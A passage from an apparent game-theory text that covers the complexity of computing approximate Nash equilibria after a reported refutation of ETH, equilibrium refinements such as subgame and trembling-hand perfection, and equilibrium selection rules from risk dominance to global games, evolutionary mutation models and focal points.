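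To argue that no much faster algorithm exists for small $\varepsilon$, researchers have to assume that some other problem is hard. Many of them used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$.

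The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it, which Fortnow and Gasarch, in *Computational Complexity*, their blog, covered under the title "The Exponential Time Refutation". Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

This has no practical consequences for solving games. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms. But any lower bound that assumed ETH has lost its support.

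### Which lower bounds survive

The refutation affects two results about finding good equilibria, both of which assumed ETH itself. Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein proved in 2015 that, if ETH holds, it takes quasi-polynomial time to find an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) extended this to every $\varepsilon$ below 1/8 and to related tasks, such as maximising one player's payoff or finding an equilibrium that uses only certain actions.

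These proofs turn a formula with $n$ variables into a game with roughly $N = 2^{\sqrt n}$ actions per player, which has a good equilibrium only if the formula has a solution. Since $N^{\log N} = 2^{(\log N)^2} = 2^n$, an algorithm that found good equilibria in far fewer than $N^{\log N}$ steps would solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows. Now that ETH is false, the proofs no longer rule out such an algorithm.

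A slightly weaker bound probably survives. Brunner and colleagues recommend going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Its equivalent form for 3-SAT states that no algorithm runs in time $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$. The new algorithms are not that fast, since $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows more slowly than any power of $n$. Brunner and colleagues show that lower bounds of this type carry over with a small loss in the exponent. They don't discuss equilibria, but in the argument above, an algorithm for games running in time $N^{(\log N)^{1-\delta}}$ would solve 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\delta/2}}$, which the older hypothesis rules out. As separate evidence, Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer had already shown that finding a nearly optimal approximate equilibrium is as hard as finding a small group of nodes, all linked to each other,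 that someone has hidden in a random network.

Finding any approximate equilibrium, good or bad, is a different matter. There is always one to find, so the game can't encode whether a formula has a solution by having an equilibrium or not. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, therefore used a separate assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. It says that solving End of the Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where $n$ is now the length of the two programs that describe the graph, and the tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than $n$ by a power of $\log n$. Rubinstein proved that in this case there is some constant $\varepsilon$ for which finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with $n$ actions each takes time

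$$n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Apart from this quantity, the bound matches Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm.

Rubinstein's assumption still stands. We can write "this node is the end of a line" as a formula of about the same length as the programs, so the new algorithms speed up End of the Line a little. But they reduce the exponent by less than a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$, and Deng and colleagues note that the assumption already allowed for savings of this size. Similarly, under the theorem as worded in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a much faster algorithm for approximate equilibria would imply an algorithm for End of the Line that runs in time $2^{O(n^{1-\delta})}$ for some constant $\delta > 0$, and nobody has found an End of the Line algorithm that fast.

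Still, the assumption for PPAD is riskier than the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Refuting the Satisfiability Hypothesis would also refute the assumption for PPAD, by the same translation into a formula, but End of the Line could turn out to be easy even if 3-SAT is hard.

Two recent results build on Rubinstein's assumption. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's search is close to optimal even if $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the game grows. The proof also uses the PCP for PPAD conjecture from *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015). According to Deng and colleagues, OpenAI has since proved that conjecture. Golowich's paper also contains a bound for a related problem, free games, that assumes ETH itself. That bound lost its support less than seven weeks after the date on the paper.

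Deng and colleagues show that, for games with more players, if Rubinstein's assumption holds, then for every $\varepsilon$ below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium takes close to quasi-polynomial time. This includes $\varepsilon = 0.99$, where a profile counts as an approximate equilibrium even if a player could gain almost the whole range of payoffs by deviating.

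One of Rubinstein's results doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD or 3-SAT. If an algorithm can learn the payoffs of an $n$-player game only by querying one combination of actions at a time, then for some constant $\varepsilon$ the number of queries it needs to find an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium is exponential in $n$.

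## Refinements that rule out unreasonable equilibria

Some of the equilibria that a solver can return are unreasonable, because expected utility ignores whatever has probability zero. For a decision $D$ of agent $i$,

$$EU_i(\sigma) = \sum_{\mathrm{pa}_D} P^{\sigma}(\mathrm{pa}_D)\; EU_i(\sigma \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$$

where the sum runs over everything the agent observes at $D$ with positive probability. An observation with probability zero has no term in the sum. The agent can plan to do anything at all in that row of its decision rule, and the profile still passes Nash's test. Game theorists say that such a situation is off the path of play.

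These rows can still matter a great deal to the other agents, as the firm's rule for applicants without a degree does in the job market equilibrium where everyone goes to university. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives an everyday example. Cars enter and leave a car park through a gap too narrow for two, and one direction, usually out, has priority. The drivers could back this rule with a threat to punish any car that breaks it, and the rule and the threat together can form a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because the drivers who would have to carry it out also want to reach their destinations, and they will still want this after somebody breaks the rule.

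A refinement is a stricter solution concept that discards some Nash equilibria as unreasonable.

### Subgame perfection

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the problem with their two self-driving taxis, which choose in turn between an expensive and a cheap hotel. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the first taxi's listed first:

| | Second taxi: expensive | Second taxi: cheap |
|---|---|---|
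| **First taxi: expensive** | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| **First taxi: cheap** | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

The second taxi sees where the first has stopped, so its strategy needs an entry for each case. The game has three equilibria in pure strategies:

| | First taxi goes to | Second taxi's plan if the first is at the expensive hotel | Second taxi's plan if the first is at the cheap hotel | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
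| **A** | expensive | cheap | expensive | 5, 3 |
| **B** | cheap | expensive | expensive | 3, 5 |
| **C** | expensive | cheap | cheap | 5, 3 |

In B, the second taxi plans to go to the expensive hotel whatever happens. The first taxi would get only 2 there, so it settles for 3 at the cheap one. The plan costs the second taxi nothing, because the first taxi never puts it to the test. But if the first taxi did stop at the expensive hotel, the second would get 2 by carrying out its threat and 3 by going to the cheap hotel. C has a similar flaw, since the second taxi plans to join the first at the cheap hotel for 1 when it could have 5 elsewhere. (This threat doesn't deter anybody, because the first taxi prefers the expensive hotel anyway.)

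Reinhard Selten proposed a remedy in 1965. A subgame of a game tree consists of a node and everything that can follow it, as long as no information set lies partly inside and partly outside. A strategy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the profile never reaches. Apart from the whole game, the taxi game has two subgames, one after each choice by the first taxi, and only A gives a Nash equilibrium in both.

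If every agent sees all earlier moves, every decision node begins a subgame. We can then find a subgame perfect equilibrium by solving the last decisions first and working backwards. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) applies the concept to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, both get nothing. With 100 coins, any division can be a Nash equilibrium, provided the responder plans to reject anything worse. But a responder who wants coins should accept even one. This leaves two subgame perfect equilibria in pure strategies. The proposer offers no coins if the responder would accept that, and one coin otherwise.

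As *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* acknowledges, people often don't play this way. In experiments, responders frequently reject small offers, perhaps partly because they would rather lose a coin than accept an insult. If so, their threat to reject such offers is credible, and coins are a poor measure of their utility.

### Subgames in a diagram

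Private information often leaves a game tree without proper subgames. In the job market game, the firm can't see temperament, so each of its information sets contains one node from the hard-working branch and one from the lazy branch. Any smaller part of the tree would cut through an information set. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect, as in one of the exercises in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015).

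Hammond and colleagues define subgames for MAIDs in a way that depends on relevance instead of the order of moves. A set of nodes forms a subgame if it meets two conditions:

- For every decision in the set, it contains every node whose CPD or decision rule can affect which rule is optimal at that decision.
- It contains every node on a directed path between two of its members.

Each way of fixing the values of the nodes outside the set gives one version of the subgame. A strategy profile is subgame perfect if it gives a Nash equilibrium in every version that some profile could reach.

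Every subgame of the tree has a counterpart in the diagram, but the diagram may also contain subgames that the tree lacks. To show this, Hammond and colleagues change the job market game so that the firm cares about education and not about temperament. Suppose that hiring a graduate is worth 3 to the firm, hiring anyone else is worth 1 and rejecting anyone is worth 0, while the worker's payoffs stay the same. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm hires only graduates and everyone goes to university. The firm would lose 1 by rejecting an applicant without a degree, but in this equilibrium every applicant has one.

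The tree has the same shape as before, so it has no proper subgames and subgame perfection does not rule out the threat. The diagram no longer has an arrow from temperament to the firm's utility, so the firm no longer needs to know the worker's temperament or decision rule. Its decision and utility now form a subgame, with one version for graduates and one for non-graduates. Rejecting is not a best response in the version for non-graduates. In the diagram's only subgame perfect equilibrium, the firm hires everyone and nobody goes to university.

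A subgame of a diagram can also leave out later events that make no difference to the decisions inside it. But the original job market game has no proper subgames even as a diagram, because the worker's and firm's decisions rely on each other.

Hammond and colleagues prove that a subgame perfect equilibrium exists in every MAID whose agents have sufficient recall. Solving the components in order, as in Koller and Milch's algorithm, finds one. Without sufficient recall there may be none, even in mixed strategies. The counterexample builds on the version of matching pennies in which Ben submits a side and later has to confirm it from memory. In equilibrium, he tosses a coin beforehand so that his two moves agree. The counterexample adds a third agent, who decides whether a message will report Ben's first move correctly or reverse it, and a fourth, who sees only the message and has to guess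 Ben's second move.

The arrows represent Ben's two moves as independent, so by the path test the third agent's decision is irrelevant to the fourth's. The diagram therefore has one subgame with a correct message and another with a reversed one. The fourth agent should trust the message in the first subgame and distrust it in the second, but must use the same decision rule in both.

### Trembling-hand perfection

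Subgames are no help when agents move at the same time. In another example from Hammond and colleagues, the security agencies of two governments each decide whether to launch a cyber-attack on the other. An attacker gains little or nothing, but an agency that is busy attacking suffers less from an attack than one that isn't. These payoffs fit the description:

| | Agency 2 attacks | Agency 2 does not attack |
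|---|---|---|
| **Agency 1 attacks** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Agency 1 does not attack** | −3, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both agencies attack and one in which neither does. But not attacking is weakly dominated, since it is worse if the other agency attacks and no better if it doesn't. If the other agency might attack by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, not attacking is worth $-3\varepsilon$ and attacking is worth $-\varepsilon$, so attacking is better for every positive $\varepsilon$.

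Selten formalized this idea in 1975. In a perturbed game, agents can't avoid mistakes, so every decision rule must give every action at least a small positive probability after every observation. A profile is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if it is the limit of equilibria of perturbed games as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. In the perturbed cyber-war, both agencies attack as often as the minimum probabilities allow, so only mutual attack is trembling-hand perfect. In any two-player payoff table, the concept excludes every equilibrium in which a player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

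The refinement here discards the equilibrium that both agencies prefer. It also relies on an exact tie in payoffs. If attacking an agency that holds back lowered the attacker's payoff by just 0.01, mutual restraint would survive if mistakes were sufficiently unlikely.

Mistakes also expose threats like the second taxi's, because every situation now occurs with positive probability. Trembling-hand perfection can go further than subgame perfection even when agents move in turn. Hammond and colleagues describe a warehouse where one robot fulfils orders quickly or slowly, and sometimes breaks things if it is quick. A second robot sees the first one's speed and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling repairs the damage but may get in the first robot's way. Their assumptions lead to these expected payoffs:

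| | Robot 2 patrols | Robot 2 does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 is quick** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Robot 1 is slow** | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In a subgame perfect equilibrium, robot 2 patrols only if robot 1 is quick. Robot 1 then gets 2 at either speed, so subgame perfection allows it to be slow. But if robot 2 sometimes makes a mistake, each mistake gives robot 1 a payoff of 4 if it was quick but 1 if it was slow, so only being quick is trembling-hand perfect.

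Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues add that a MAID and the corresponding game tree always have the same trembling-hand perfect equilibria, so the choice of representation doesn't matter for this refinement.

### Beliefs after a surprise

When everyone goes to university, Bayes' rule gives the firm 0/0 for the probability that an applicant without a degree is hard-working. David Kreps and Robert Wilson dealt with this in 1982 by making beliefs part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy profile together with a probability distribution over the nodes of every information set. It has to meet two conditions:

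- At every information set, the agent who moves there does as well as possible from that point on, given these beliefs and the other agents' strategies.
- The beliefs are the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives for some sequence of profiles that use every action with positive probability and approach the profile in question.

On the path of play, the second condition amounts to Bayes' rule. Off the path, it rules out some strange beliefs. For example, if an agent who knows nothing about the weather does something unexpected, the condition doesn't allow anyone to change their beliefs about the weather as a result.

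Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium when combined with suitable beliefs, but a sequential equilibrium need not be trembling-hand perfect. Mutual restraint in the cyber-war is a sequential equilibrium because neither agency ever has to act after an unexpected move.

To apply the concept to the job market, suppose that hard-working people fail to go to university with a small probability $\varepsilon_h$ and lazy people with a small probability $\varepsilon_l$. An applicant without a degree is then hard-working with probability

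$$x = \frac{\varepsilon_h}{\varepsilon_h + \varepsilon_l}$$

As both numbers shrink to zero, $x$ can approach anything from 0 to 1, depending on their ratio, so the firm may hold any belief. It rejects the applicant for certain if $x$ is below 1/3. If $x$ is exactly 1/3, it may hire with any probability up to 3/5, the most this equilibrium allows. Every equilibrium where everyone goes to university therefore survives.

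The other two families do too. If nobody goes, only a graduate would surprise the firm, and any rule for graduates is optimal under some belief. In the equilibrium where applicants randomise, the firm meets both graduates and non-graduates, so nothing surprises it. All of these equilibria are also trembling-hand perfect, given suitable mistakes.

In-Koo Cho and Kreps argued in 1987 that sequential equilibrium allows beliefs that make no sense given the agents' payoffs. Their intuitive criterion tests an equilibrium by imagining that an agent with private information deviates:

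1. For each type of this agent, find the most it could get from the deviation if the other agent responded optimally to some belief or other. If this is less than the type gets in equilibrium, the other agent should give that type probability zero.
2. If some remaining type would then be certain to gain by deviating, discard the equilibrium.

If step 1 excludes every type, the criterion places no restriction on beliefs.

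The criterion would matter if only a quarter of workers were hard-working and a degree cost a lazy person 6. In one sequential equilibrium of that game, nobody goes to university and the firm rejects everyone, because it would assume that any graduate was lazy. But a lazy person gets 0 in this equilibrium and at best 5 − 6 = −1 from going to university. Only a hard-working person could gain from going, so the firm should hire a graduate. A hard-working person would then get 4 instead of 0 by going, so the criterion rules out this equilibrium.

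In the original game, the criterion excludes none of the three families of equilibria, so the worker's expected utility can still be 5, 4 or 3.5. When everyone goes to university, a hard-working person gets 4 and a lazy one 3, and either would get 5 if the firm hired them without a degree. Both types could therefore have a reason to deviate, and the firm can still believe that an applicant without a degree is probably lazy. When nobody goes, everyone gets 5, while with a degree a hard-working person could get at most 4 and a lazy one at most 3. Neither type has a reason to deviate, so the firm can hold any belief about a graduate.

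### What a deviation shows

These concepts don't specify why anyone would deviate, but the equilibrium where everyone goes to university depends on the reason. Suppose people skip university only by mistake, and hard-working and lazy people are equally likely to do so. Then $x$ is 1/2, so the firm should hire people without degrees, and nobody needs one. The equilibrium requires lazy people to make this mistake at least twice as often as hard-working people. Selten's definition permits this because it requires only that some pattern of vanishing mistakes support the equilibrium.

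Roger Myerson proposed in 1978 that mistakes with larger losses should be much rarer than mistakes with smaller losses. If the firm rejects everyone without a degree, a hard-working person loses 4 by failing to get one and a lazy person loses 3. Hard-working people should therefore make this mistake much less often, so an applicant without a degree is almost certainly lazy and the firm is right to reject them.

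Cho and Kreps instead treat a deviation as a deliberate choice that others can interpret. A lazy person is better off skipping university if the chance of a job without a degree is above 3/5, and a hard-working person only if it is above 4/5. Since a lazy person would want to skip university whenever a hard-working person would, a stricter test in the same paper requires the firm to conclude that an applicant without a degree is lazy. This removes the equilibria in which the firm would sometimes hire such an applicant. The equilibrium in which it never would remains, so everyone may still go to university.

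A deviation may also show that the agent isn't rational, which undermines any prediction based on rationality. Suppose Ann can end a game at once, which gives her 2 and Ben 0, or give Ben a turn. Ben can end the game, which gives Ann 1 and him 3, or give Ann another turn. Ann then chooses either 4 for herself and 2 for Ben, or 3 for herself and 5 for Ben. At this last step she would take 4. Ben foresees this, so he would end the game to get 3 rather than 2. Ann should therefore end it immediately, to get 2 rather than 1. These choices form the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

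If Ann gives Ben a turn anyway, she has done something a rational Ann was not supposed to do. Under Selten's interpretation, Ben should regard this as a slip and still expect her to take 4 at the end. But he might reasonably wonder whether she will choose 3 instead. If he thinks the probability that she will is above 1/3, he should give her another turn. A rational Ann who expects him to think so gains by not ending the game at the start, since she gets 4 instead of 2.

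Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made an objection of this kind in 1989. Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality does lead to the outcome that working backwards predicts. The theorem doesn't resolve the objection, which concerns what Ben would believe if Ann did something that the theorem rules out. Payoffs alone don't determine what he would believe, because that depends on why people like Ann behave unexpectedly.

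### Refinements and consistency

Henk Norde, Jos Potters, Hans Reijnierse and Dries Vermeulen found a more general difficulty in 1996. They considered solution concepts for finite payoff tables with mixed strategies, and asked for three properties:

- **Existence:** every game has at least one solution.
- **Rationality for one agent:** in a game with a single agent, every solution maximises expected utility.
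- **Consistency:** if some agents commit themselves to their part of a solution and leave, the remaining strategies are a solution of the game that the others still have to play.

Nash equilibrium has all three properties. It is consistent because each remaining agent faces the same strategies as before, so its best responses are the same. Norde and his co-authors proved that no other concept has all three, so any refinement that discards even one Nash equilibrium in one game must lack at least one of them.

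We can illustrate the proof by adding two officials, Cara and Dan, to the cyber-war. Cara shows heads or tails. An agency that attacks pays a fine of 12 if she shows heads and receives a reward of 12 if she shows tails. Dan guesses which side she will show. He wins 1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong, and Cara wants him to be wrong. If he guesses tails, he also gets a bonus of 1/2 for each attack.

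If nobody attacks, Cara and Dan both toss fair coins, and the fines and rewards cancel out on average. If the expected number of attacks is $A$, Cara must show heads with probability $1/2 + A/8$ to keep Dan indifferent. An attacker then expects to lose $3A$, which is more than it can gain by attacking (twice the probability that the other agency attacks). The four-player game therefore has only one equilibrium, in which neither agency attacks.

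Any concept that satisfies existence and selects only Nash equilibria must include this equilibrium, as trembling-hand perfection does. If Cara and Dan now commit to their coin tosses and leave, the expected fine is zero and the agencies are back in the original cyber-war. By consistency, mutual restraint should be a solution there too, but trembling-hand perfection excludes it. Norde and his co-authors showed that suitable extra players can be found for every equilibrium of every finite game.

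A rational agent may not have to care about consistency. While Cara is still playing, she would respond to a higher risk of attacks by showing heads more often, but she can't do this once she has committed herself. An agent that worries about mistakes has good reason to treat the two situations differently, so the result is a weaker objection to trembling-hand perfection than it first appears. But the result applies equally to any rule that always picks one equilibrium out of several, including rules based on risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when agents are unsure what the others will do.

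## How one equilibrium is selected from several

Equilibrium selection is the choice among the equilibria that remain after refinement. Refinements based on mistakes or on beliefs after a surprise never eliminate a strict equilibrium, which is one where every agent would lose by deviating alone. Both pure equilibria of the stag hunt are strict, so these refinements can't choose between them. A hunter who deviates alone loses 1 when both were going to hunt stag and 3 when both were going to hunt hare, and a slight doubt about the other hunter doesn't make deviating worthwhile.

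There may be a great many of them. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose one of $n$ actions, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Ben's best responses are the actions that Ann is most likely to choose, and hers are the actions that he is most likely to choose. In equilibrium they must therefore randomise over the same set of actions, with the same probability for each action in it. Every non-empty set will do, so the game has

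$$2^n - 1$$

equilibria. That makes 3 for two actions, 1,023 for ten and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Only $n$ of them guarantee a match. If Ann and Ben randomise over $k$ actions, they match with probability $1/k$.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, describe two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win. If Ann aims at the equilibrium where both say 1 and Ben at the one where both say 50, the result isn't an equilibrium at all, and neither wins anything. (This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where equilibrium strategies are interchangeable.)

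### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two selection rules in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every agent gets more in it. Risk dominance instead compares how much the agents would lose by deviating alone:

| | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to each hunter** | 4 | 3 |
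| **Each hunter's loss from deviating alone** | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| **Product of the two losses** | 1 | 9 |

The equilibrium with the larger product of losses is risk-dominant, so risk dominance favours hare, although payoff dominance favours stag. We must multiply the losses rather than add them because the units of utility are arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten, both products grow tenfold and the comparison stays the same, whereas a sum would give her losses ten times the weight.

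In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is also the best response to a partner who chooses by tossing a fair coin. Against such a partner, stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare has an expected payoff of 3, so hare is risk-dominant.

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two rules conflict. Both hunters can see that they would both prefer to hunt stag. But Ann should hunt stag only if she is more than 75% sure that Ben will too, and she cannot infer from the payoffs or his rationality that he will. Harsanyi later changed his mind and relied on risk dominance in a theory he published in 1995.

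Risk dominance makes its own extra assumption, that the agents start with roughly even uncertainty about what each other will do. This is plausible for strangers but plainly wrong for two people who have hunted stag together for years, and following the rule would lower each hunter's payoff by 1.

Neither rule selects an equilibrium in games with a symmetrical conflict of interest. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a version in which matching on A gives the players 10 and 7, matching on B gives them 7 and 10, and failing to match gives them nothing. Neither equilibrium is better for both players, and the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 70 in each.

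### Private doubts about the payoffs

The stag hunt assumes that both hunters know the payoffs exactly and know that they both do. Relaxing this assumption slightly can remove all equilibria but one. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme's example is an investment game in which a player who invests gets $t$ if the other invests too and $t - 1$ otherwise:

| | Other invests | Other does not invest |
|---|---|---|
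| **Invest** | $t$ | $t - 1$ |
| **Do not invest** | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, investing is better if $t$ is above 1, and not investing is better if $t$ is below 0. If $t$ is between 0 and 1, the game has two pure equilibria. Subtracting 3 from every payoff in the stag hunt and dividing by 4 gives this game with $t = 1/4$.

Now suppose that neither player knows $t$. Each sees a private estimate $x$, equal to $t$ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Morris and Shin (2000) analyze this case in *Global Games*, assuming that all values of $t$ are equally likely beforehand. A player who sees $x$ then expects $t$ to be $x$ on average, and thinks the other's estimate is as likely to be above $x$ as below it.

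A player who sees an estimate below 0 won't invest. Someone whose estimate is just above 0 must therefore reckon with a probability of almost 1/2 that the other player has seen a negative number and will stay out. Investing is then worth about −1/2 at best, so this player won't invest either. In general, if nobody with an estimate below $k$ invests, then nobody below a new and higher border does. The new border is the $x$ that solves

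$$x = \Phi\!\left(\frac{k - x}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the right-hand side is the probability that the other player's estimate is below $k$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the border moves from 0 to about 0.15, then 0.25, then 0.31, and approaches 1/2. The same argument from the other end starts with players who see more than 1 and must invest, and brings the upper border down through 0.85, 0.75 and 0.69, also towards 1/2. Only one strategy survives, which is to invest if the estimate is above 1/2 and not if it is below.

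The noise can be as small as we like. If $t$ is 0.4 and $\sigma$ is 0.01, both players can be practically certain that they would each gain about 0.4 by investing together, yet they almost certainly won't invest. Investing is risk-dominant when $t$ is above 1/2, so the threshold is the same as under Harsanyi and Selten's rule. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise vanishes in two-player games with two actions each. In the stag hunt, with $t$ at 1/4, both players hunt hare.

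The threshold stays at 1/2 when a large population plays and the payoff from investing is $t - 1$ plus the proportion of others who invest. A player at the threshold then acts as if this proportion were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Morris and Shin argue that this reconciles Harsanyi with Kadane and Larkey, who wanted each player simply to use subjective probabilities. If those probabilities are uniform, both approaches give the same answer. They offer the uniform belief as a shortcut for working out what will happen, and don't suggest that players go through the whole deletion argument.

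In a laboratory experiment on a related game about speculative attacks, Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino found that more than 92% of participants used a threshold. This is only mild support, because people would also use a threshold if they just found investing more tempting as the prospects improved.

The weakness of this method is that the equilibrium it selects depends on the kind of noise. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, show that other small doubts select other equilibria. One of their examples, from Morris and Shin, adds a public signal that both players see. A sufficiently pessimistic signal pushes the threshold towards 1 and a sufficiently optimistic one pushes it towards 0, even though the players' private estimates are much more accurate. Each player gives the public signal extra weight because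 the other has seen it too.

Weinstein and Yildiz also use a game that Ariel Rubinstein devised in 1989. Suppose that $t$ is either 2/5 or −2/5, with equal probability. Ann sees which, and if it is 2/5, her computer sends Ben a message. His computer confirms the message, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on, but each message gets lost with probability 1/2, which ends the exchange. If Ben receives nothing, he thinks with probability 2/3 that $t$ is negative and Ann is staying out, so he doesn't invest. If Ann's computer sends a message and gets no reply, she thinks with probability 2/3 that the message never reached him, so she doesn't invest either. The argument extends step by step to any number of messages. After twenty messages, both players know that $t$ is 2/5, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, yet neither invests.

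If we replace −2/5 with 6/5, the same reasoning leads to the opposite result. If Ben hears nothing, he thinks that $t$ is probably 6/5 and that Ann is investing, so he invests, and both players invest after any number of messages. Players with practically the same beliefs about $t$ therefore behave in opposite ways, depending on a possibility that both have ruled out. Weinstein and Yildiz prove a similar but more general result. If each action would be dominant for some payoffs, then an arbitrarily small change in beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. A theorist who can't observe beliefs at every level can therefore safely rule out only actions that aren't rationalizable, and in the stag hunt both actions are rationalizable.

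That conclusion depends on what counts as a small change. In both versions of the message game, the players initially assign probability only 1/2 to $t = 2/5$. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris instead require the players to be nearly certain of the true payoffs at the start. Under this stricter standard, small doubts can still force both players to stay out at $t = 2/5$, but they can't force both to invest, so risk dominance keeps an advantage. The standard makes sense if the players' information comes from a known process, but much less sense if they simply start with their beliefs.

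### Rare mistakes in a large population

Models without uncertainty about payoffs can also lead to risk dominance. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) considers a population whose members mostly switch to whatever has been doing well but occasionally "mutate" to another action. H. Peyton Young published a similar theory in the same year.

In a population of 100 hunters, each plays the stag hunt against all the others in every round. Each chooses a best response to what the others did last time, except that with a small probability $\varepsilon$ a hunter mutates and does the opposite. Without mutations, a population that starts out all hunting stag or all hunting hare never changes. Mutations can move it from one to the other. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if more than three quarters of the others do it, so 25 simultaneous mutations are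 enough to make everybody switch from stag to hare, while the reverse switch takes 76. The probabilities of these events shrink like $\varepsilon^{25}$ and $\varepsilon^{76}$, so as mutations become rarer, the share of time the population spends hunting hare approaches 100%.

The prediction is unique because mutations connect the two equilibria and occur equally often in both. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object to the equal rates. If mutations are experiments, people who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to try anything else, while people stuck in the worse equilibrium have more. Making mutations ten times rarer in one equilibrium would not change the prediction, because a constant factor makes no difference in the limit as mutation rates approach zero. But if the rate is $\varepsilon$ when most people hunt hare and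 $\varepsilon^{\alpha}$ when most hunt stag, with $\alpha$ above about 3, the population spends nearly all its time hunting stag. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a hundred, a successful stag hunter would then deviate less than once in a million rounds.

Bergin and Lipman prove that, in any model of this kind, suitably chosen mutation rates can support any long-run outcome that is possible without mutations. They conclude that the theory needs an account of why people mutate. The long-run outcome also depends on how people choose when they are not mutating. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that a population whose members imitate success, instead of calculating best responses, can settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

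The long run can also be extremely long. If each of the 100 hunters mutates with probability 1/100, then 25 or more mutate in the same round about once every $10^{27}$ rounds. A population of this size therefore stays where it started for any realistic period. The theory is more useful for small groups, in which a few mutations can move the group to another equilibrium.

### Focal points

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, even if it makes no difference to the payoffs. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested this idea in *The Nature of Salience* (1994) by asking people to name a year or an English city. People who gave the first answer that came to mind often named the year of their birth or their home town. Others knew they would be paid if their answer matched an anonymous partner's, and most of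 them named London and 1990, the year of the experiment.

A rule that uses only payoffs could not select London, because every city has the same payoff and swapping two cities' names leaves the payoff table unchanged. A rule that uses only a MAID could not select it either, because a MAID's tables give probabilities and utilities but not what an action's name brings to mind.

The extra assumption is that the same thing stands out to everyone and that everyone expects this. It often holds within a culture, but there is no general way to predict what will stand out, so the theory can explain many results more easily than it can predict them. Focal points are also much less effective when interests conflict. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2008 that when players preferred different options, a payoff difference of only 2% could make them match less often than if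 they had chosen at random.

A label also doesn't help if the players need to do different things. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) compares two traffic problems. Drivers who meet head-on need to both keep left or both keep right, so a custom of driving on the left solves their problem. At a crossroads, one driver should go and the other should stop. If the drivers can't tell their roles apart, a custom of going or of stopping is useless, and in the only stable state of a large population, half of the drivers go. A traffic light solves the problem by giving the two drivers different roles, much as the signals in a correlated equilibrium do.

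### Team reasoning

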